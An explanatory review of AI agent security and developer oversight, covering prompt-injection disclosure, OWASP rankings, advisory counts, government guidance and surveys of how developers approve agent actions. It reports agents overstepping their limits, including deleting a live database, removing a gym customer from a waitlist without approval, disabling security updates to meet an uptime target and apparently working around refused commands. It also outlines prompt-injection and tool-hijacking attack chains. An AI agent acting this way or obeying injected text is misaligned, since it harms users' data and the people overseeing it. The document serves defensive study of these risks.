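Most of these rules are recent. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least 20 in 2024. Piao and colleagues date the first mention of prompt injection to 2020, in a policy from Asana, which makes project management software. That date is hard to believe, because the term dates from 2022 and the paper gives March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another.

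A company's response to an actual report may differ from its policy. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe telling 67 vendors that a stranger's email could hijack email agents. Only 22 formally acknowledged the risk, which doesn't mean they fixed it. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, so prompt injection can qualify as a vulnerability.

### Old names for new flaws

Most published flaws in LLM software belong to types that are older than LLMs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "openai", "langchain" or "mcp". The most common CWE type was code injection, with 24 cases. Command injection accounted for 22, and a closely related type for another 19. Unsafe deserialisation, where a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker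 may have altered, also accounted for 22. The study found no new type of coding mistake specific to LLMs.

That result is less surprising given what advisories are for and how they classify problems. An advisory usually tells people which version of a package to install, so maintainers have less reason to publish one about a problem they can't patch. About four-fifths of these advisories already had a fix when they were collected. A CWE number also describes the mistake in the code, which may be only the last part of an attack.

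Consider a hypothetical agent with a tool that searches for files:

1. A web page tells the agent to look for a file whose name contains a shell command.
2. The model passes that name to the search tool.
3. The tool pastes the name into a command line without checking it.
4. The operating system runs the attacker's command.

The maintainer would probably file this as command injection, which is accurate because the third step is a coding mistake. The well-known fix is to pass the name separately so that the system can't run it. But after the update, instructions on a web page can still lead the agent to search for a file of passwords, and the repaired tool will find it. A developer who reads only that version 2.1 fixes a command injection flaw could reasonably believe the problem is solved.

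Shifat and colleagues describe a real advisory about much the same sequence of events. An attacker's prompt influenced the input the model passed to a tool, the software didn't check that input properly, and another component executed it.

GitHub's advisories have no field that records whether an LLM was involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. They then classified 100 advisories by hand, all for packages that implement LLM features or commonly support them, using a list of LLM risks from the security organisation OWASP. The CWE label alone would not have revealed that prompt injection played a part in 18 of these advisories, or that ten of those 18 also involved "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an LLM more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

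Supply chain risk was the largest group, with 44 advisories. This probably reflects the sample more than LLMs, because other developers build on open-source packages, so a flaw in almost any of them could count as a supply chain risk.

### What 602 advisories measure

The project behind OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used these advisories to test programs that scan source code for flaws. They recovered suitable vulnerable code for 446 of them. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had rated 12 of these 446 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

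The most common type was authorisation bypass, with 77 advisories, where the software let someone do something they had no permission to do. Path traversal, where a crafted file name reaches outside the permitted folder, had 31, and command injection had 30. These are ordinary mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenClaw can use its owner's files, passwords and command line. A missing check can therefore do much more damage than it would in a program without that access.

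The total shows how many flaws people found, reported and published. It rises if the code is bad, but also if many people examine the code or the maintainers are unusually open. OpenClaw was extremely popular and anyone could read its source code, so a high count was likely even if its code was no worse than other agents'. A company that fixes flaws on its own servers may publish nothing.

Comparing products by their advisory counts is therefore risky. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that an OWASP survey of 53 agent projects counted 57 advisories for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. OpenClaw has about 27 times as many advisories as Claude Code, but that doesn't mean it is 27 times as dangerous. OpenClaw isn't among the survey's top five, so the survey must have covered different projects or a different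 period.

Advisory counts also don't show how many flaws attackers used or how many owners installed the fixes, and they largely miss failures of the model's judgement. If OpenClaw obeys a convincing email from a stranger, all its code may have worked as its programmers intended. Zhang and colleagues excluded such failures from their classification, which was sensible for a study of source code.

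Automatic scanners would not give a better count. Two widely used scanners together flagged only 31% of the 217 later advisories that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing. With rules written specially for agents, one scanner flagged 67% and the other 75%. The test was lenient, because a scanner passed if it flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed. When the researchers ran the improved scanners on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 warnings by hand, only six were real flaws.

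### OWASP's list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation best known for a list of the top ten risks in web applications. It published a similar list for LLM applications in 2023, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. Prompt injection was already first in the early version that CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes, and it has stayed there. The rest of the list changed considerably between the 2025 and 2026 editions:

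| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (of computing or money) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Not listed | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |
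| System prompt leakage | 7 | Not listed |

The rise of excessive agency fits the spread of agents, since an LLM that only writes text has few permissions to misuse. The fall of improper output handling is harder to explain. This category covers software that uses a model's output without checking it, as the file-search tool did. Shifat and colleagues found it in 12 of their 100 advisories.

For the 2026 edition of its top ten, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents, and the two differed sharply on prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP wrote that the attack would not make the list if incidents alone decided the ranking. OWASP's explanation is that developers work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public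 databases.

That may be true, but the same argument could support a high ranking for almost any rare event. Incident databases may also record an attack's result and omit its cause, as advisories do. If a malicious email makes an agent reveal customer records, someone may reasonably file the incident under sensitive information disclosure. Or the experts may overrate the attack because researchers demonstrate it so often. A count of public incidents can't distinguish between these explanations.

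OWASP's 2025 list ranks prompt injection as the top risk and defines it broadly, as any input that manipulates a model beyond its intended controls. That definition includes most jailbreaks. Many vendor policies that accept reports of prompt injection exclude jailbreaks, so a vendor could reject a report of something that OWASP classifies as the top risk.

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project released a separate top ten list of risks for agents. A companion report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, followed in 2026. Help Net Security writes that the previous year's edition of the report listed plausible threats, while this one cites CVE numbers, vendor advisories and breaches for nearly every type of risk. One example is a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let the agent's output change the limits of its sandbox.

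OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, which shows that the attack can contribute to many kinds of failure. Help Net Security cites this figure to support its headline that prompt injection drives most agent failures in production, but the figure doesn't measure how many failures the attack caused. OWASP's incident data for LLM applications suggests that prompt injection probably didn't cause most of them.

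The agent report also discusses Replit's deletion of a live database, which involved no attacker. OWASP argues that an attacker could have exploited the same excessive permissions through prompt injection, so companies should not assign accidents and attacks to separate teams. Disclosure policies tend to separate accidents from attacks because they cover flaws that an outsider could exploit.

By 2026, OWASP advised developers to assume that prompt injection would eventually succeed. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of LLM risks, recommended "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access and do. Companies that sell such controls sponsor the project, but researchers without products to sell had reached much the same conclusion.

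### A vulnerability that no patch removes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about prompt injection well before agents became common. ThreatDown, a security company, reported the warning under the title *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. In December 2025, David C of the NCSC called this familiar comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

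David C still thought the history of SQL injection was relevant. People first described the technique in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer defaults came after a decade of breaches. David C expected a similar wave of breaches if companies added LLMs to most of their applications as carelessly.

David C proposed treating prompt injection as a problem of an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as code injection. An ordinary confused deputy misuses its authority because of a flaw that a developer can correct, but an LLM stays confusable whatever the developer does. Prompt injection is therefore both a vulnerability and a limitation of the model, which makes it a poor fit for a disclosure system designed around patches.

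David C therefore advises that when an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. An agent reading a stranger's email should then be able to do only what the stranger could do. David C also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection completely. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may not be a good use for an LLM, which is unusual advice from a security agency.

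### Six agencies on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. These groups mostly concern what people allow an agent to do and how they supervise it. Prompt injection isn't one of the five, and the guidance has a separate section on risks that agents inherit from LLMs.

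To illustrate privilege risk, the agencies describe an agent that handles a company's purchasing and has wide access to its contracts and financial systems. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* describes how an attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments in the agent's name. The logs look normal because the agent is allowed to do these things. A patch for the minor tool would stop this attacker, but the agent would still have far more access than it needed.

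One of the behaviour risks involves no attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates, because they require restarts. It would meet its target but leave the system open to attack.

In its summary, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* adds that agents should not have broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. This guidance is stricter than most of the vendors' advice. A coding agent that runs with a developer's own passwords and cloud credentials would be hard to describe as low-risk, even if each task is routine.

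The Australian agency repeated its warning in August, after an AI assistant made changes in a gym's booking system without approval. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The agency classed this as an agent pursuing its user's goal in an unintended way. A software maintainer might have classed it as a missing authorisation check, because a booking system that enforced its own rules should have refused both changes.

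## Do developers act on what they believe?

Developers often have firm views about what an agent should never do, but they approve nearly everything it asks for. Salerno and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on both. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. Eight of the survey respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about those requests.

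### Limits and habits

Here are some of their answers:

| What respondents said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| They would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| They would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| They would never grant root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% |
| They would never let an agent delete things | 23.4% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
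| They skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| They approve permission requests by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These shares can't be added together, because respondents could choose several answers. The same person may carefully read a request to delete a folder but skim a request to run tests, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

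The table suggests that some people broke their own rules, but it doesn't prove it. About 66 respondents would never grant access to sensitive data, and about 36 had become less careful. These could be entirely different people, because the two groups add up to 102, fewer than the 107 respondents. The researchers published only totals, so outsiders can't check the overlap.

One interviewee didn't want Claude to change any settings on their computer or in their project, but often approved its requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. They had also sometimes given the agent full permission, after which it created extra files and edited a project's documentation.

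A developer can also break a rule without approving anything. Claude Code reads files without asking for permission, so a developer who would never grant it access to passwords has to keep them out of its reach beforehand.

Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% claimed to fully understand their agents, yet 62.6% doubted that the agents' actions matched their reports. At least 41 people must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who understands agents well has good reason to distrust their reports. But almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none, and one said they understood only "observable things", such as the agent's output.

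One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while fixing a bug. Codex then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether it was still following them. An agent may legitimately try another method after a refusal, but the developer may wrongly believe that refusing one command ruled out the whole approach.

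People probably also overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Product records don't rely on people's memory of what they did. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It didn't say how many users or what period either figure covered.

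The increase is poor evidence that users became more careless. Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most prompts, available to everyone on 10 July. The people still answering prompts in August may therefore have differed from those answering them in March, or may have been using Claude Code for different work.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness on its own. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of which are dangerous. A developer who reads them all and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 97%, but so will one who refuses three at random. A researcher has to know which requests were dangerous to tell these developers apart.

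Anthropic's experiment with paid testers met this condition, because the company had planted the dangerous commands itself. The testers refused only 13.6% of them. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had seen at least 50 other prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many.

However, the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic was using the results to argue for auto mode, so an independent replication would be valuable.

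Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything out of habit. But a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting a different design.

Users' settings are perhaps stronger evidence, because people choose them in advance. By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Careful reading can't explain these figures, because these settings stop the requests from appearing. Some of those users may have been working in an isolated environment, where skipping the requests can be reasonable.

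### Approving what they had ruled out

Salerno and colleagues cite *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment that compared what people said they wanted with what they later approved. Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant but excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, so the results on how people respond to permission prompts may not apply to developers.

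The assistant attempted 18 actions over an imaginary day of emails, appointments and travel. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

There were three groups:

- **Approval of every action (34 people):** Participants allowed or refused each action.
- **Automated review (44 people):** A model approved some actions and left the rest to the participant. It left all seven overreach actions to them.
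- **Rules set in advance (35 people):** Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action and 54% in the group with automated review. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the automated review group did not.

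The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still asked before taking most actions, and participants usually approved them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Before the simulated day began, Yan also asked participants how an assistant should handle particular actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" for an overreach action but then set a rule that made the assistant ask for approval. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. About half of the group did this at least once.

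Changing one's mind isn't always a mistake. A person who dislikes the idea of an assistant spending money may be happy to buy travel insurance for $12. The assistant asked 31 people in the rules group about calling the airport to confirm a flight. All of them agreed, and the call could have done little harm. Participants also had no real money or data at stake, and most finished in about 11 minutes.

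Yan can't explain why the rules group approved more. Recruitment for that group also continued after the other two groups were complete, although the original random sample gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so their sense of control did not reliably indicate how much overreach they had blocked.

The result matters for the 22.4% of respondents in the practitioner survey who refuse to give an agent blanket permission and prefer it to ask each time. Being asked lets them stop the agent, but it protects them only if they sometimes say no.

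### Before, during and after the agent's work

Permission prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They describe four kinds of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** Developers write standing instructions or list things the agent must not delete.
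- **Planning together:** They agree on a plan with the agent and divide the work into small tasks.
- **Monitoring:** They watch the agent work and intervene if something goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards:** They read the code, test it, or ask another model to check it.

In the interviews, developers talked most about reviewing the finished work and rarely watched an agent while it was running. The researchers suspect this was because most tasks were small and finished quickly. In the 2026 survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. This is consistent with the interviews, because a developer can notice a problem and stop an agent without watching every step.

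Dhanorkar and colleagues also found four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Developers also often trusted the agent's work when they didn't know enough about the subject to judge it. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit".

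At first, one researcher saw these shortcuts as risky, while the other saw them as ways of coping with too much information. After returning to the interviews, they agreed to call the shortcuts imperfect but necessary.

These shortcuts seem reasonable for ordinary programming mistakes, since nobody can check everything. They offer much less protection against an agent that misuses its access, which even a full code review can miss. For example, a plan to update a login page won't mention a hidden instruction that the agent finds halfway through. Many developers still treated review as their main safeguard.

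*From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026) reaches a related conclusion about writing secure code. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers recruited between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them do programming tasks with Google's Gemini CLI. Each task involved a security decision, but the instructions didn't mention security.

*From Preventive to Reactive* argues that engineers now think about security mainly when they review code, whereas they used to think about it while writing code. One engineer said that security considerations "take a backseat in my head" with AI tools. The researchers didn't watch anyone program without AI, so the evidence for this change comes from engineers' own accounts.

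There is stronger evidence that knowledge did not reliably affect behaviour. The paper states in one passage that none of the 14 engineers asked for secure code in their first request, and in another that 12 did not. Either way, most did not ask for it, although they had discussed security in their interviews shortly before. Only two found a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one that the engineer hadn't considered.

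The researchers divided the engineers into those who started work before LLM tools were common, those who started as the tools spread, and those who had had them throughout their careers. More experienced engineers named vulnerabilities more precisely, while junior ones more often expected to catch problems in review. But an engineer's group didn't predict whether they would do well. The two engineers who found unmentioned problems came from the first and second groups.

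This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. Nobody had more than five years of professional experience, and two successes are too few to compare three groups. The groups are also questionable, because the paper places an engineer with two years' experience in the group that started before LLM tools and one with four years' in the group that started later.

One experienced engineer was alarmed to realise during the session that the agent could run scripts on their computer. Another had already taken away an agent's permission to change files after it repeatedly made unwanted edits. They had come up with such precautions without guidance from their employers.

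Some evidence, however, points to more oversight. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined agent-written pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for code written by people.

This could mean that developers became more careful after their initial enthusiasm. But Agarwal and colleagues cite another study that found individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. They also warn that their results depend on how they define a review. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the person who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for code written by people. Agents' code looks better reviewed than human code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but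 worse reviewed if they don't.

Developers may also have become stricter about the code they accept in review while paying less attention to permission prompts for the commands an agent runs to produce it.

### What developers had installed

Developers also decide how much an agent can access when they connect it to other tools. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Among those who did, the top 1% ran at least 13.

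Of the developers with an MCP server, one in seven (about 7% of all the developers) had at least one security problem in their setup, and one in 12 had a problem that Snyk rated high or critical. Snyk also found 392 cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions, which agents read to learn how to use the tools.

Snyk sells a product for managing these risks, and its sample included early adopters of that product, who may use more agents than most developers or take more care with them. A security finding also doesn't mean that a breach occurred. The figures show that connecting agents to outside services was common by June 2026, but not how many developers had considered the risk. Some may have checked each server carefully, while others had one installed by their employer.

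### Why people approve what worries them

Fatigue is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and one practitioner described reading every approval request as "exhausting". Wang, Li and Tian note that a single job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of requests, each of which interrupts the developer to work out what a command does. Fatigue would explain why people become less careful over time, but not why someone with a new agent would turn the checks off before seeing any requests.

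Time pressure can have the same effect on someone who isn't tired. An interviewee with three hours to deliver work said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned only to test the result. Another thought that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. In the practitioner survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning, or skipped it, because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined the three reasons, so the answers don't show which mattered most.

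Other developers pay less attention because they have limited the possible damage. Of the respondents, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and three interviewees paid less attention to requests in one. Another interviewee relied on backups and version control to undo mistakes. These are good reasons to worry less about deleted files, but backups don't help if an agent sends a password to a stranger. A sandbox helps only if it keeps the password out of the agent's reach or stops the agent from sending it out.

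Some developers also accept the risk knowingly. If reading a request takes 15 seconds, reading 100 of them takes 25 minutes. That may not be worthwhile for a prototype the developer will throw away next week, but it probably is when the agent can reach a live customer database. In the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer said they were happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line. In the practitioner survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

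This may help explain the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to frequently approve actions without close review. They may have judged the risk acceptable. Alternatively, heavy users may encounter more problems and also get more tired of approval requests. But the engineer who was surprised that an agent could run scripts could not have chosen to accept that risk, because they didn't know about it.

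Fatigue and time pressure probably explain most of the careless approvals. People who skip the requests altogether are more likely to do so because they work in a sandbox or accept the risk. None of these studies recorded developers' real decisions along with their reasons at the time, so it is uncertain how much each explanation accounts for.

In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. That makes sense for accidents, as long as the work stays similar, because an agent that has handled a task well many times will probably do so again. But past reliability is a poor guide to attacks, because even a hundred successful sessions with a developer's own code are little evidence of how the agent will behave when it first opens a file written by someone trying to hijack it.

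## What caused the changes?

Developers' complaints about agents are often about deleted files and exposed passwords, whereas comments on Copilot in its early years were more often about licences and insecure suggestions. At least four things could explain such a shift, and each should leave a different pattern over time:

| Possible cause | Pattern it should leave |
|---|---|
| Publicised incidents | Concern jumps soon after a famous case, centres on that kind of failure, and then fades |
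| Experience of more capable agents | Concern grows as people give agents more work, and they describe things that happened to them |
| Warnings from trusted people and institutions | Concern follows a warning, starts among people who read such warnings, and borrows their terms |
| New users with different concerns | The average shifts as more people adopt agents, while existing users answer as before |

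These causes can also interact. A widely reported deletion may prompt someone to post about their own, and a developer may ignore a warning until their own agent misbehaves.

### Two Reddit trends

*Move Fast and Mend Things* has the largest body of dated evidence. Its researchers, most of them at Google, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used an LLM to pick out about 575,000 that described harm or distress connected with AI and sort them into categories. The monthly total of these posts rose throughout the period, so they also looked at each category's share of it. Concerns about agents' privacy and security grew steeply in early 2026, faster than the dataset as a whole.

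The researchers link this rise to OpenClaw and to a new Claude feature for operating a computer. In most posts about runaway agents, people described something an agent had done without their approval. One person came back to find their whole home directory gone. In another case, a coding agent ran into an installation error and tried to fix it by running a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the user's computer.

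Runaway agents were still a small part of what people complained about, accounting for 8,933 posts (1.6%). Prompt injection and jailbreaking, which the researchers put in one category, accounted for 3,493 (0.6%).

The trend for coding tools looks different. Akhond and colleagues found that security and privacy complaints about these tools peaked in mid-2025, declined, and then held fairly steady until the data ended in March 2026.

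Both trends could be accurate, because the two teams counted different things. Akhond and colleagues kept only complaints about coding tools. A complaint that OpenClaw had deleted someone's email would belong in the Google team's data but not in theirs. Their data also ended three months earlier.

They also had far fewer posts. Their 446 complaints over 39 months come to about 11 a month, so a dozen posts about one event could create a peak.

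The Google team's choice of forums may have exaggerated the rise. The team selected the 1,000 forums where AI harm made up the largest share of posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. This method might have excluded a forum whose users worried about AI in early 2025 but later lost interest, while it would have included one that had recently filled up with complaints about agents. Choosing forums by their content in early 2025 might have produced a flatter trend.

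### Complaints per post

A count of complaints means little without knowing how much people were posting in total. In Akhond and colleagues' data, 130 of the complaints named Cursor and 16 named Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Reddit users had written about 24,000 posts about Cursor and 22,000 about VS Code, so the rates are:

- **Cursor:** 130 ÷ 24,000 = 0.54%
- **VS Code:** 16 ÷ 22,000 = 0.07%

Complaints were about seven times as common in posts about Cursor as in posts about VS Code. People discussed Cursor more, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. The number of posts doesn't measure how often each tool did damage or how much work people gave it, so the difference doesn't show that VS Code is safer.

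VS Code is also a general-purpose editor, so many posts about it are presumably unrelated to AI, and each of these lowers its rate. Its AI features come from extensions, so a user whose files disappear may blame the extension by name. Another 31 complaints named Copilot, which is available as a VS Code extension. Counting all 31 against VS Code would raise its rate to 47 ÷ 22,000, or 0.21%, about three times as high, without any change in how the tools behaved.

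Counting complaints without accounting for the number of posts can also obscure trends. If complaints stayed at 12 a month while the number of posts about coding tools doubled, the number of complaints per post would halve, but a chart of monthly complaints would be flat. Akhond and colleagues charted the number of complaints, so the rate could have risen or fallen during the steady period after mid-2025.

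### From licences to deleted files

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues collected comments about Copilot, and Akhond and colleagues studied more recent posts. Comparing the two suggests that developers stopped worrying about licences and insecure code and started worrying about deleted files and secrets. Part of this change must be real, because the original Copilot could not delete anything. But the researchers' methods would have produced some of the apparent change even if developers' concerns had stayed the same.

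Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues kept a Reddit comment only if it contained one of six words, such as "leak" or "security". This filter would have excluded a hypothetical complaint that "Codex wiped my project folder overnight", but kept a comment that Copilot "might violate the GPL", a common open-source licence. Akhond and colleagues would probably have rejected the licensing comment, because they were looking for problems such as unauthorised access, data loss and poor handling of private information. Each team's criteria tended to exclude a topic that was prominent in the other's results.

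Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues chose the six words because they had reliably led to relevant comments on Hacker News and Stack Overflow, so their search could also easily have missed a worry that was common only on Reddit.

The forums differed too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched five forums on Reddit, including r/opensource, whose members probably care about licences. Akhond and colleagues included forums devoted to a single product, such as r/cursor, where users go for help when something breaks. They also analysed the posts that start discussions, which are probably more likely than replies to report a personal mishap.

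Concern about secrets changed less than it seems, because people already feared exposure before agents were deployed. Copilot's early critics worried that it would reproduce passwords and private code from its training data. Later users often worried that an agent would open a password file on their own computer.

A fairer comparison would apply the same criteria to the same forums every year. Even then, tracking a single product would not hold the technology constant, because Copilot later gained an agent mode.

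### What Stack Overflow asked

Stack Overflow has surveyed developers about AI every year since 2023. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents volunteer, and that Stack Overflow reaches most of them through its own channels, so regular users of the site are more likely to hear about it. The questions have also changed:

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
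|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | New question |
| Favourable towards AI tools | Over 70% | About 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Distrusts their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | New question |
| Worries about agents' security and privacy | – | – | 81% | – |

A dash means there is no figure to compare. The adoption figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and Tech Brew (2025) reported the increase in distrust.

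Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026, the question covered the use of "AI tools or AI agents" in the respondent's job in general. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to define professionals differently that year.

The change to the trust question matters more. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* asked how much people "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools". Of 33,244 respondents, 33% trusted it at least somewhat and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked 14,304 people how much they "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", and offered a different set of answers. The most common answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 16% for many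 tasks but not important decisions, and 6.6% for many tasks, including important decisions.

Stack Overflow added these four groups together and announced that trust had risen to more than 87%, from 31% a year earlier. That comparison is unsound because a developer who "somewhat" distrusted AI in 2025 could have said in 2026 that they trust it when they can check it, without changing their mind. The 31% also doesn't match the 33% in the 2025 results.

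The question about favourability is more comparable, although Stack Overflow slightly reworded its answers. The small rise in favourability could also be due to a change in who answered. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users were favourable, compared with 62% of all respondents. If, for example, 45% of everyone else was favourable and daily users grew from half of respondents to 65%, overall favourability would rise from 58% to 62% without anyone changing their opinion. The number of people who answered this question also fell from 33,412 to 14,428, and those who dropped out may have felt differently about AI.

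The 2025 survey included a statement specifically about agents: "I have concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents." Of 28,930 respondents, 56% strongly agreed and 25% somewhat agreed. Because the statement combines security and privacy, the results don't show how many respondents feared hijacked agents and how many feared that an AI company would keep users' code. Stack Overflow's summaries of the 2026 results don't include a comparable figure.

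### Did famous incidents change minds?

The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, according to the developer magazine ADTmag (2026). In July, Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database and a hacker got a destructive prompt into Amazon Q. Those incidents came too late to explain why four in five respondents were worried about agents, or why about 19,200 had no plans to use AI to deploy or monitor software, work in which an agent can damage a live system.

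Publicized incidents may have contributed to the mid-2025 peak in complaints on Reddit. Across all of Akhond and colleagues' data, about 11 posts concerned the destruction of live systems and about eight concerned prompt injection. If most of these appeared in July 2025, they would have stood out against an average of 11 complaints a month. Some users may also have been more willing to report their own problems after reading about Lemkin's. The later decline is consistent with publicity having caused the peak. However, about 84 posts described destructive actions on files, mostly deletions, and many of these were people's own mishaps.

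*Move Fast and Mend Things* shows a clear reaction to events in posts grieving for lost AI companions, which jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Concern about agents seems to have grown more gradually. But the researchers charted the grief posts by week and the agent posts by month, which could hide a short spike in the latter, and they picked these examples to show different patterns. One incident they cite, a Claude-powered agent's deletion of a company's database, reached the news in late April 2026, too late to have started a rise in early 2026.

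### What experience can explain

Many people were describing their own sessions, which suggests that their complaints came more from experience with agents than from famous incidents. The timing also fits, since the rise in early 2026 came soon after OpenClaw and similar products let many more people give an agent access to their files and accounts.

Experience can also make people less worried. Some of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues relaxed once an agent had proved reliable, whereas an engineer in another study took away an agent's permission to change files. These developers drew different lessons from different experiences, so the average level of concern could stay the same even as many individuals changed their minds.

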